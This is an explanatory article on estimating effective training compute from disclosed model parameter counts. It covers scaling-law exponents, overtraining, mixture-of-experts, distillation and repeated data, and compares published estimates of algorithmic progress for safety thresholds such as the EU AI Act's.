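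Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 set-up, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. For small models, that was about as long as the whole run should have been, so they needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. This made the best amount of data look too high at small compute budgets, and so it seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it really does.

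Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The rest of the gap closed when the researchers chose the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. They kept the learning rate constant during each of these runs, so the result of about 0.50 doesn't depend on decay.

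Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a simpler explanation. The 2020 study left out embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, and most of its models were small. By their fit, embeddings make up half of a model that has about 10 million other parameters, but well under 1 per cent of a model of Chinchilla's size. Using the Epoch AI constants, they simulated 20 models in the 2020 study's size range without counting the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

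The two explanations overlap, since both teams find that the way of counting parameters distorts the result at small scale. They disagree about how much this leaves unexplained, perhaps partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first found an exponent of 0.88, then corrected for batch size and got 0.73. Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure. Porian and colleagues reproduced the uncorrected one, so they had more to explain. On either explanation, the problem fades as models grow, and 3.5x is the wrong figure for a frontier model.

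### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly supports an exponent near one half, though its estimates vary more than the original three. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its guidance. *InfoLaw* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.5445 to calculate how far a training run departs from the optimum. With that exponent, 2.5x the parameters would be equivalent to 5.4x the compute.

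*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects exponents from many studies. For ordinary transformers trained on text, the recent ones include 0.458 for a model from the OLMo family and 0.575 for a model another team trained as a comparison for a different architecture. With these exponents, 2.5x the parameters means 7.4x and 4.9x the compute. The training text also matters. DeepSeek's researchers got exponents of 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578 on three datasets, which give 7.7x, 5.7x and 4.9x. The rule can fail badly outside text. One study of a model trained on text, video and images found an exponent of 0.37 for vision, which would turn 2.5x the parameters into about 12x the compute.

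Some of this spread comes from the fitting method. The usual method, the second in the Chinchilla study, is to train models of several sizes at each compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the optimal size. The real curve isn't quite a parabola, so this estimate can be slightly off. Czech and colleagues show that the error is the same factor at every budget, and so doesn't change the exponent, if the sampled sizes are centred on the true optimum. But if the sizes drift away from the optimum as budgets grow, the exponent will be wrong.

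Meta's published token exponent for Llama 3 is 0.537, which leaves 0.463 for parameters and implies that a model 2.5 times larger needs 7.2 times the compute. Czech and colleagues fitted the loss formula directly to points they had read off Meta's chart and found that the parabola method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model. They estimated that this error cost 6.5 per cent of the training budget, or $1.4 million. In the Llama 3 loss formula they used for simulations, the ratio of β to α is about 0.97, which gives a parameter exponent of 0.49 and 6.4 times the compute.

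*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponent is exactly one half. In this theory, one part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the amount of training, because of the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities. Two other parts fall in inverse proportion to the model's width and depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of N. Both α and β are then one third, and the square rule holds exactly.

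The formula fits two sets of training runs well, but one of them is the reconstructed Chinchilla data from which Epoch AI had already estimated exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the exponents are exactly equal. Liu and Gore present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

A more serious challenge concerns the loss formula itself, which treats the penalties for parameters and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact: scaling both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects added up. The Meta researchers therefore raise the sum of the two penalties to a further power, k:

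L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On their own 134 training runs, this reduced the average error in predicting three much larger runs from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. On another team's data, the error for the largest runs fell only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent.

The new formula keeps the relation a = β/(α+β), so the square rule still follows when α and β are close, but the fitted exponents change. Videau and colleagues report that the old and new formulas give different best ratios of tokens to parameters, and that the gap grows to a hundredfold at frontier scale. Small errors in the exponent build up over a long extrapolation but matter much less over a single 2.5x step, which is all Google needed for its estimate.

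*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that choices about the formula, training set-up and fitting can change a study's conclusions significantly, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. For text, about 6x is a reasonable central figure, but anything from 5x to 7x is consistent with respectable estimates.

### A worked example

The refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues show where the 6x comes from:

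L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The calculation starts with a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and multiplies the parameters, the tokens or both by 2.5. Converting the losses into effective compute also requires the exponent of the baseline curve, which Pearce and Song give as γ = αβ/(α+β), or 0.178 here. The increase in effective compute is the ratio of the reducible losses raised to the power 1/γ (about 5.61).

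| | Starting model | 2.5x parameters | 2.5x tokens | 2.5x both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 175 billion | 70 billion | 175 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Penalty for finite parameters | 0.0815 | 0.0593 | 0.0815 | 0.0593 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.0752 | 0.0752 | 0.0538 | 0.0538 |
| Reducible loss | 0.1567 | 0.1344 | 0.1353 | 0.1130 |
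| Physical compute | 1x | 2.5x | 2.5x | 6.25x |
| Effective compute | 1x | 2.4x | 2.3x | 6.2x |

For the last column, the ratio of reducible losses is 0.1567/0.1130 ≈ 1.386, and 1.386^5.61 ≈ 6.2. The total loss falls by only about 2 per cent, from 1.974 to 1.930.

Training a model with 2.5 times the parameters on the same text takes 2.5 times as many operations and gives 2.4 times the effective compute. The further increase from 2.4 to 6.2 times comes entirely from the added data. A developer who announces a model "2.5 times as large" has usually also trained it on a lot more text, but the parameter count doesn't measure the added text.

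By the same formula, making the model six times as large without adding data would raise effective compute only 4.7x. Reaching 6.2x through parameters alone would require about 9.1 times as many, or roughly 635 billion, and 9.1 times the training FLOP. Because the data penalty stays at 0.0752, even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would reach only about 61x. That limit is far outside the range of the data behind the formula, so the exact number is unreliable.

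The result for scaling both parameters and data is fairly robust, since the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues give 6.1x for the same step. The result for scaling parameters alone is less robust. It drops from 2.4x to 2.0x because those constants attribute more of the loss to limited data, so a larger model without more data helps less. Videau and colleagues also found that this type of formula has its largest errors for models whose parameters and data are out of balance.

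### The lower end of the range

Doubling both the parameters and the tokens gives 2² = 4x the compute, well short of 6x. The likeliest source of the remaining factor is better methods, because Google includes algorithmic progress in its definition of effective compute. If the new model's methods are 1.5 times as efficient as the old ones, the total is:

4 × 1.5 = 6x

If parameters and tokens both grow by a factor of m, the methods must supply the remaining factor of 6/m². That is 1.5 for a model twice as large and about 1.24 for one 2.2 times as large. If the model is at least about 2.45 times as large, the methods don't need to contribute anything.

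A lower exponent or more data could also turn 2x into 6x. A lower exponent alone would require a to be about 0.39, but the lowest of the text estimates above is 0.45. With more data, twice the parameters and three times the tokens give 5.9x under the Epoch AI constants, with unchanged methods. Czech and colleagues write that developers often train their small and medium-sized models on more data than the compute-optimal amount, but still frequently train their largest ones close to it. Since the framework is about frontier models, better methods seem the more natural explanation, though the company may have had a mixture of better methods and more data in mind.

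On this reading, if parameters grow by 2 to 2.5x, algorithmic progress contributes little, at most a factor of 1.5 out of the 6. If methods became three times as efficient between rounds of tests, a model would need only √2 ≈ 1.4 times the parameters to reach 6x.

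## Models whose parameter count misleads

The square rule works for two models if both trained on about the same number of tokens per parameter, used every parameter on every token, learned from ordinary text, and had enough fresh text. Developers often break these conditions, usually to save money, and an estimate of effective compute based on parameter count can then be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

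### Gopher and Chinchilla

Until 2022, developers mostly used larger training budgets to add parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues list four models with between 175 and 530 billion parameters, each trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Gopher was trained on about 1 token per parameter, and the largest of the four, MT-NLG 530B, on only about 0.5. Chinchilla was trained on 20 and outperformed all four on a wide range of tests. MT-NLG had 7.6 times Chinchilla's parameters but only about 1.5 times its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

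Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but about 2.3 times its effective compute, according to the loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. On a compute-optimal baseline, the formula gives Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher about 2.5 × 10²³, half the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher. The square rule would give Chinchilla a sixteenth of Gopher's effective compute, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40 and puts the two models in the wrong order.

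### Small models trained on far more text

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, has too much text for its size instead of too little. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training set of about 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta used more compute on this model than DeepMind did on Chinchilla, which has almost nine times the parameters. Researchers call training a small model on this much data overtraining, but the term doesn't mean that the developer made a mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also pay to run the model, which takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model saves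 them money for as long as people use it.

The effective compute of Llama 3 8B follows from the refitted formula:

- Penalty for finite parameters: 482.01 / (8 × 10⁹)^0.3478 ≈ 0.173
- Penalty for finite data: 2085.43 / (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658 ≈ 0.032
- Reducible loss: 0.173 + 0.032 = 0.205

A compute-optimal model with the same reducible loss as Llama 3 8B would have about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens, and would take about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. On this baseline, that is Llama 3 8B's effective compute, which is 18 per cent of its physical training compute.

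Effective compute must be lower than actual compute here. The baseline curve shows the least compute that can reach each loss with the reference method, so any other split between parameters and tokens needs more operations to reach the same loss. The small number of parameters accounts for 85 per cent of the remaining reducible loss, and more text can't reduce that part. Even with unlimited text, a model of this size would only reach an effective compute of about 3.3 × 10²³ operations.

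This model's parameter count instead understates its training compute. A compute-optimal model with 8 billion parameters would take about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so someone judging by size alone would underestimate the actual model's effective compute by a factor of 17 and its physical compute by a factor of 94.

Meta's choice can still save compute overall. Llama 3 8B took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP more to train than the equivalent 34-billion-parameter model, but it uses about 5 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token when it runs, so it makes up the difference after about 11 trillion tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) tested the same trade-off at a much smaller scale, using models trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Once the comparison accounted for the compute needed to run them, the best small overtrained models beat the compute-optimal model on all eight tasks.

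The figure of 1.3 × 10²³ is rough because it applies the formula far outside the range of the data behind it. The Chinchilla study's runs used up to about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Meta used. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give 2.9 × 10²³, more than twice as much. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana and colleagues, 2024) found that quality keeps improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that the usual way of fitting the formula overestimates how much extra text helps in very data-heavy runs. If the same bias applies here, the true figure is lower.

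The baseline also has errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts loss less accurately as the gap in compute between the small runs and the predicted run grows. When Videau and colleagues used low-compute runs to predict 112 high-compute ones, this type of formula was off by an average of 3.5 per cent for models near the optimal ratio, where the baseline curve lies. That error is larger than the 2.4 per cent difference between the predicted losses of Llama 3 8B and Chinchilla.

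The calculation also assumes the same training method and text quality as Chinchilla's. It predicts a slightly higher loss for Llama 3 8B than for Chinchilla, yet the fine-tuned version scored 69.4 per cent on MMLU, nearly 2 points more than Chinchilla. Fine-tuning may explain some of the difference, but Meta also credits better data for much of its models' improvement. Including those gains would raise the effective compute.

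Overtraining also distorts comparisons within a family of models. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model to be about compute-optimal and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly the same number as the smallest model.

| | Llama 3 405B relative to Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 51x |
| Training tokens | 1.04x |
| Physical compute | 53x |
| Effective compute by the refitted formula | about 270x |
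| Effective compute by the square rule | about 2,600x |

Because both models were trained on almost the same text, physical compute grows in proportion to parameters, not to their square. Effective compute grows faster than physical compute because only the small model's training used operations inefficiently.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every parameter acts on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes all the experts. The active parameters are the ones that process a given token, which are those in the selected experts and in the parts of the model that all tokens share.

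The N in 6ND counts only the active parameters, because the model does no computation for a token in the experts that the gate does not select. Using the total parameter count multiplies the estimate by the ratio of total to active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Overestimate from using the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18x |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16x |
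| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 21x |

The figures for Large 3 come from its developer, Mistral (2025). Those for Large 4, released in October 2026, come from the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), which cites Mistral's technical documentation. *Mistral Large 4*, on the Austrian site news.at, reports that the model card lists about 52 billion active parameters. Each token passes through 4 of the model's 128 experts, plus one that all tokens use.

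The active count gives the right physical compute but understates how good the model is, because the experts a token doesn't use still hold knowledge that other tokens draw on. Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, measured the difference in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) by training over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They defined efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs. This is effective compute divided by physical compute, with a dense model as the reference method.

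The strongest influence was the activation ratio A, the share of experts that act on each token. At every budget they tested, a lower ratio gave a lower loss, down to the lowest they tried, 0.8 per cent. The size of the experts also mattered, with an optimum in the middle of the range. For experts of about the best size and a budget of 10²² FLOP, their fitted law comes to roughly:

efficiency leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^(−0.65)

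A dense model has A = 1 and a leverage of about 1. Leverage rises to about 4 when A is 10 per cent and about 7 when A is 3.1 per cent. The small constant would keep leverage below about 15 even in an extremely sparse model.

The leverage also grows with the budget. According to the fitted constants, each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about a quarter at an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent, so no single multiplier converts a mixture-of-experts model's compute into effective compute at every scale. Other researchers concluded in 2022 that the advantage fades as models grow, but Tian and colleagues think they found this because they trained every model on the same amount of text. In Tian and colleagues' own runs, a mixture-of-experts model does best with less computation per token and more tokens than a dense model with the same budget. They note that Samira Abnar and colleagues also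 found in 2025 that larger, sparser models do better at a fixed budget.

To test the law, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took about 7.2 times the compute. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, which they treat as a tie. But by the refitted Chinchilla formula, a gap of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to about 20 per cent in effective compute, so if Ling-mini-beta was behind by that much, its real leverage was nearer 6. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks against the dense model's 44.0, but scored only 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

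Ling-mini-beta therefore performs like a dense model with about seven times its active parameters, or about a third of its total. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, performs like a 7-billion-parameter dense model, which is only 2.5 times its active count. If Ling-mini-beta's ratio of about seven also held for Mistral Large 4, that model would match a dense one with around 340 billion parameters, but nobody has published a test of this at that scale.

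The square rule still holds when both models have the same expert structure and are compared by computation per token instead of total parameters. Tian and colleagues estimated that the best amount of computation per token grows as the training compute budget raised to the power of 0.51 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.54 for dense ones. With these exponents, 2.5 times the computation per token corresponds to 6.0 times the training compute for mixture-of-experts models and 5.4 times for dense ones.

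### Distillation

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that came next in the text. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that an already trained teacher model assigns to every token in the vocabulary at each position. These contain more information than a single correct answer because they also show which other tokens were plausible. The student can therefore reach a lower loss than its parameter count and number of training tokens would suggest, in which case the square rule underestimates its effective compute.

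*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM as model families that have benefited from distillation. In Meta's published benchmark results, Gemma 2 9B scored 72.3 per cent on MMLU, 3 points above Llama 3 8B, though the two models differ in much more than distillation.

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, but a teacher that is too much better than the student makes the student worse, because the student can't imitate it well. Their formula predicted student losses to within about 1 per cent.

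Whether distillation saves compute depends on which computation is counted. Training the student takes about 6 × student parameters × student tokens operations. Running the teacher on the student's text adds 2 operations per teacher parameter per token, and training the teacher also took compute. For example, a student might have 1.82 billion parameters and be trained on 512 billion tokens, while its teacher has 7.75 billion parameters and was trained on 155 billion tokens. These sizes are within the range of the experiments, but the pairing is only an illustration.

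| What counts | Compute |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 1.28 × 10²² FLOP |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.35 × 10²² FLOP |
| All three | 2.07 × 10²² FLOP |

The total varies by a factor of 3.7. The first row applies when a teacher's stored predictions are used to train many students. The last applies when a company trains a teacher for one student and has no other use for it.

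When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, distillation always produced a worse student than using all the compute for ordinary training. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Even then, ordinary training always caught up given enough text and compute, though larger students needed more compute to reach that point. Distillation therefore saves a developer compute only by reusing what already went into the teacher.

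The teacher's compute makes little difference to a safety trigger based on effective compute, because the developer works out the student's effective compute from the student's own loss. It does matter when someone divides effective compute by physical compute to measure how much methods have improved. If the physical total omits the teacher's compute, the benefit of a larger model looks like algorithmic progress.

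Counting all of a teacher's compute toward its student would often be unreasonable too. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models after pretraining. Adding the large model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Llama 3 8B's total would make that total 54 times as high, even though Meta also released the large model as a product. A fair share would depend on how many models the teacher helped train and how many people used it, which outsiders rarely know.

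### Repeated and machine-written text

The square rule requires 2.5 times the text for 2.5 times the parameters, but a developer that runs out of text can train on the same text again. 6ND counts repeated tokens in full, while *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula assumes the model sees each token only once. The formula therefore overestimates how much repeated text helps, and applying the square rule to the parameter count of a model trained this way overestimates its effective compute.

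In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) extended the formula to cover repeated text. They found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns, and that for up to about four epochs, repeated text is nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Adding code to the training text allowed a further doubling of the data.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after about five epochs for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300.

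Suppose a company has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and wants a model with 175 billion parameters, 2.5 times Chinchilla's size. The model needs 3.5 trillion training tokens, or 2.5 epochs. If repeated tokens are worth 0.9 times as much as fresh ones, the refitted formula gives an effective compute increase of 5.9x, compared with 6.2x for fresh text. If they are worth only half as much, the increase is 4.4x. One 2.5-fold increase in model size is therefore fairly safe, but a second would take 6.25 epochs, past the point where repeated tokens lose half their value.

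If the amount of text is fixed, more compute eventually makes the model worse. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, enlarging the model or adding epochs raises the loss, so effective compute falls as physical compute rises. The older approach, which treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text, can't represent this because repetition never has a negative value in it. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

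With a fixed amount of unique text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. Training on one part of the data repeatedly before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out, even with the same number of parameters, tokens and epochs. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for frontier models.

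A developer can also use one model to generate new training text for another. This resembles distillation, except that the student is trained only on the words the teacher produced, not on its probabilities. A 405-billion-parameter model uses about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token, about 17 times the 4.8 × 10¹⁰ needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on it. The smaller model's 6ND doesn't include the compute used to generate the text. How much the text raises effective compute depends on its quality, which neither the parameter count nor the token count measures.

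### What a disclosed parameter count is good for

A model's total parameter count indicates how much memory it needs and, if the model is dense, roughly how much compute it takes to run. The count is little guide to the scale of training unless the developer also discloses the number of training tokens, including repeats. With that number, and the active parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model, readers can estimate the physical compute used in training.

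Estimating effective compute also requires knowing how many of the tokens were unique, whether the model learned from a teacher, and how the training methods and text compare with those of the reference model. A measured loss on suitable text would reflect all of these factors, but companies seldom publish one that outsiders can compare. Without it, the conversion from 2.5x to about 6x is reasonable for two models that one developer built with the same recipe at different sizes, but unreliable for most other pairs.

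Total parameters grew 1.56x and active parameters 1.2x between Mistral's last two large models, Large 3 and Large 4. The square rule gives an estimated increase in effective compute of 2.4x from the total count and 1.4x from the active count. Either estimate could be far from the real increase if Mistral changed the amount of training text or its methods.

Even the physical compute of Large 4 is uncertain. Exame reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, but doesn't give the training time or the number of tokens. With 49 billion active parameters, pretraining would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count by mistake would put that point at 1.6 trillion tokens. According to news.at, Mistral doesn't state in its documents whether the model falls into the AI Act's systemic-risk category.

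## How much better algorithms add, and the yearly growth of effective compute

Developers improve their methods between models. Researchers express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit.

Published estimates of the gain per year range from about 1.6x to about 60x. Over five years, the lowest estimate compounds to about 10-fold and the highest to nearly 800 million-fold. The estimates differ partly because of noise and partly because researchers have used "algorithmic progress" to mean different things. The term usually covers better training text as well as better algorithms.

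### Reaching an old result with less compute

The most direct way to measure progress in algorithms is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. As their fixed level, they used the accuracy that AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, achieved on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, training a network to the same accuracy took 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year.

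This method needs no theory of how performance depends on compute, but it measures progress at only one level of performance on one task. AlexNet was also an early, unrefined design, so some of the 44x probably came from fixing its inefficiencies. And the result doesn't show how well the 2012 methods would have done with far more compute, which is what effective compute is meant to measure.

### Adding time to a scaling law

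Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated progress in language models in 2024, using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They added the passage of time to the usual loss formula. In simplified form:

L = E + A/(N·p^t)^α + B/(D·q^t)^β

Here t is the time in years. Each year, better methods let a developer reach the same loss with p times fewer parameters and q times fewer tokens. Training compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so the compute needed falls by a factor of p × q. If p were 1.5 and q were 2, it would fall by a factor of 3 each year.

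Better algorithms added about 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, and the total gain over the period was about 22,000x.

Anson Ho, who led the study, is now one of its sharper critics. His essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, uses updated data and gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5x to 64x a year for algorithmic progress. The model also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, showed that this makes the estimate of progress too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, because the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute, and too high if those developers use less compute than others. Ho accepts that the true growth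 rate might be as much as nine times slower than he estimated.

### Removing innovations one at a time

An experiment can separate the effects of methods and compute because the researcher controls both. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, varied one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

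Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than 2x, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type of language model that Transformers replaced. The researchers directly measured a combined gain of 7.9x.

This was far too little to explain 22,000x, so they tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. As compute grew, a modern Transformer and one with older components improved at nearly the same rate, but the gap between Transformers and LSTMs widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

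Gundlach and colleagues then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by the 2020 scaling law | 352x |
| From that scaling law to Chinchilla's split of compute | 3.7x |
| Other innovations, whose gains don't depend on scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The total is equivalent to 2.1x a year since 2012. The 2024 study's estimate of 22,000x is 6.5 times this one. Better data, better tokenisers or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

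The weak point of the 352x figure is its extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each, and the figure lies about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond that data, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The researchers also found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But their finding that most individual innovations are worth little doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

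### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models all do well on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and chose the values that best fit this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

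A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. The formula lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

To convert capability into compute, the researchers needed to know how much capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing its methods. They used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at four sizes, and fitted a line to each:

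C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. On average, k was 0.168. For frontier models, excluding those distilled from other models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore that a year's improvement in methods helps as much as using e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute.

Only twelve models determine k, and the results differ among the three model families. The original Llama models give 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1x and 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

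A single capability number also doesn't show which abilities each developer's models are better or worse at. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A company that concentrates on abilities with many benchmarks would therefore seem to have more efficient methods than one that concentrates on abilities no benchmark measures.

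### Catching up with the leaders

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got much higher figures from recent language models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He fixed levels of performance, as Hernandez and Brown had done for images, using average benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each level, he drew a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

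The median line fell by 16x a year. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most, which fell by 57x a year, and he rounded this to 60x. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the compute, which is a rate of about 40x a year.

The individual lines ranged from 2.1x to about 30,000x a year, so small choices about the data matter a great deal. Anson Ho gives an example of how absurd this method's results can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute for similar performance. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year. OpenAI's methods were probably already better than xAI's, and the field's methods hadn't improved fivefold in that month.

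Scher says he measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Later developers can copy known methods and train on the leading model's answers. Effective compute at the frontier depends on the leading developers' own progress, which may be slower because they have no better model to learn from.

In the comments on Scher's post, a critic added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models score higher partly because they use extra computation while answering, which isn't included in a count of training operations. Scher estimates overall catch-up progress at 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x. The critic's forecast for the following year implied about 13x, so their estimates were closer than a reader might expect from their argument.

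### New estimates from 2026

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of better text and better algorithms. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Over the six years, better text alone gave a gain of 12.0x and better recipes alone gave 3.7x. Changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44x, about three times too much. In the MIT experiments, the separate gains overstated the combined gain by almost the same factor.

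Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is lower than 3x. Some gains may appear only at larger scales, other benchmarks might reward other improvements, and most of their text collections came from the same web crawl. They didn't test text written by experts or other models. On the other hand, they think careful selection may help large models less than small ones, because large models need so much text that a developer can't throw most of it away.

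A cost comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests a similar rate, although its author says he isn't an expert. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The author guesses that 6x of this came from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the chips better, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better text. Only the last two reduce the number of training operations, together by 40x, or 1.7x a year.

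### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | Period | Performance measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on text, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1x |
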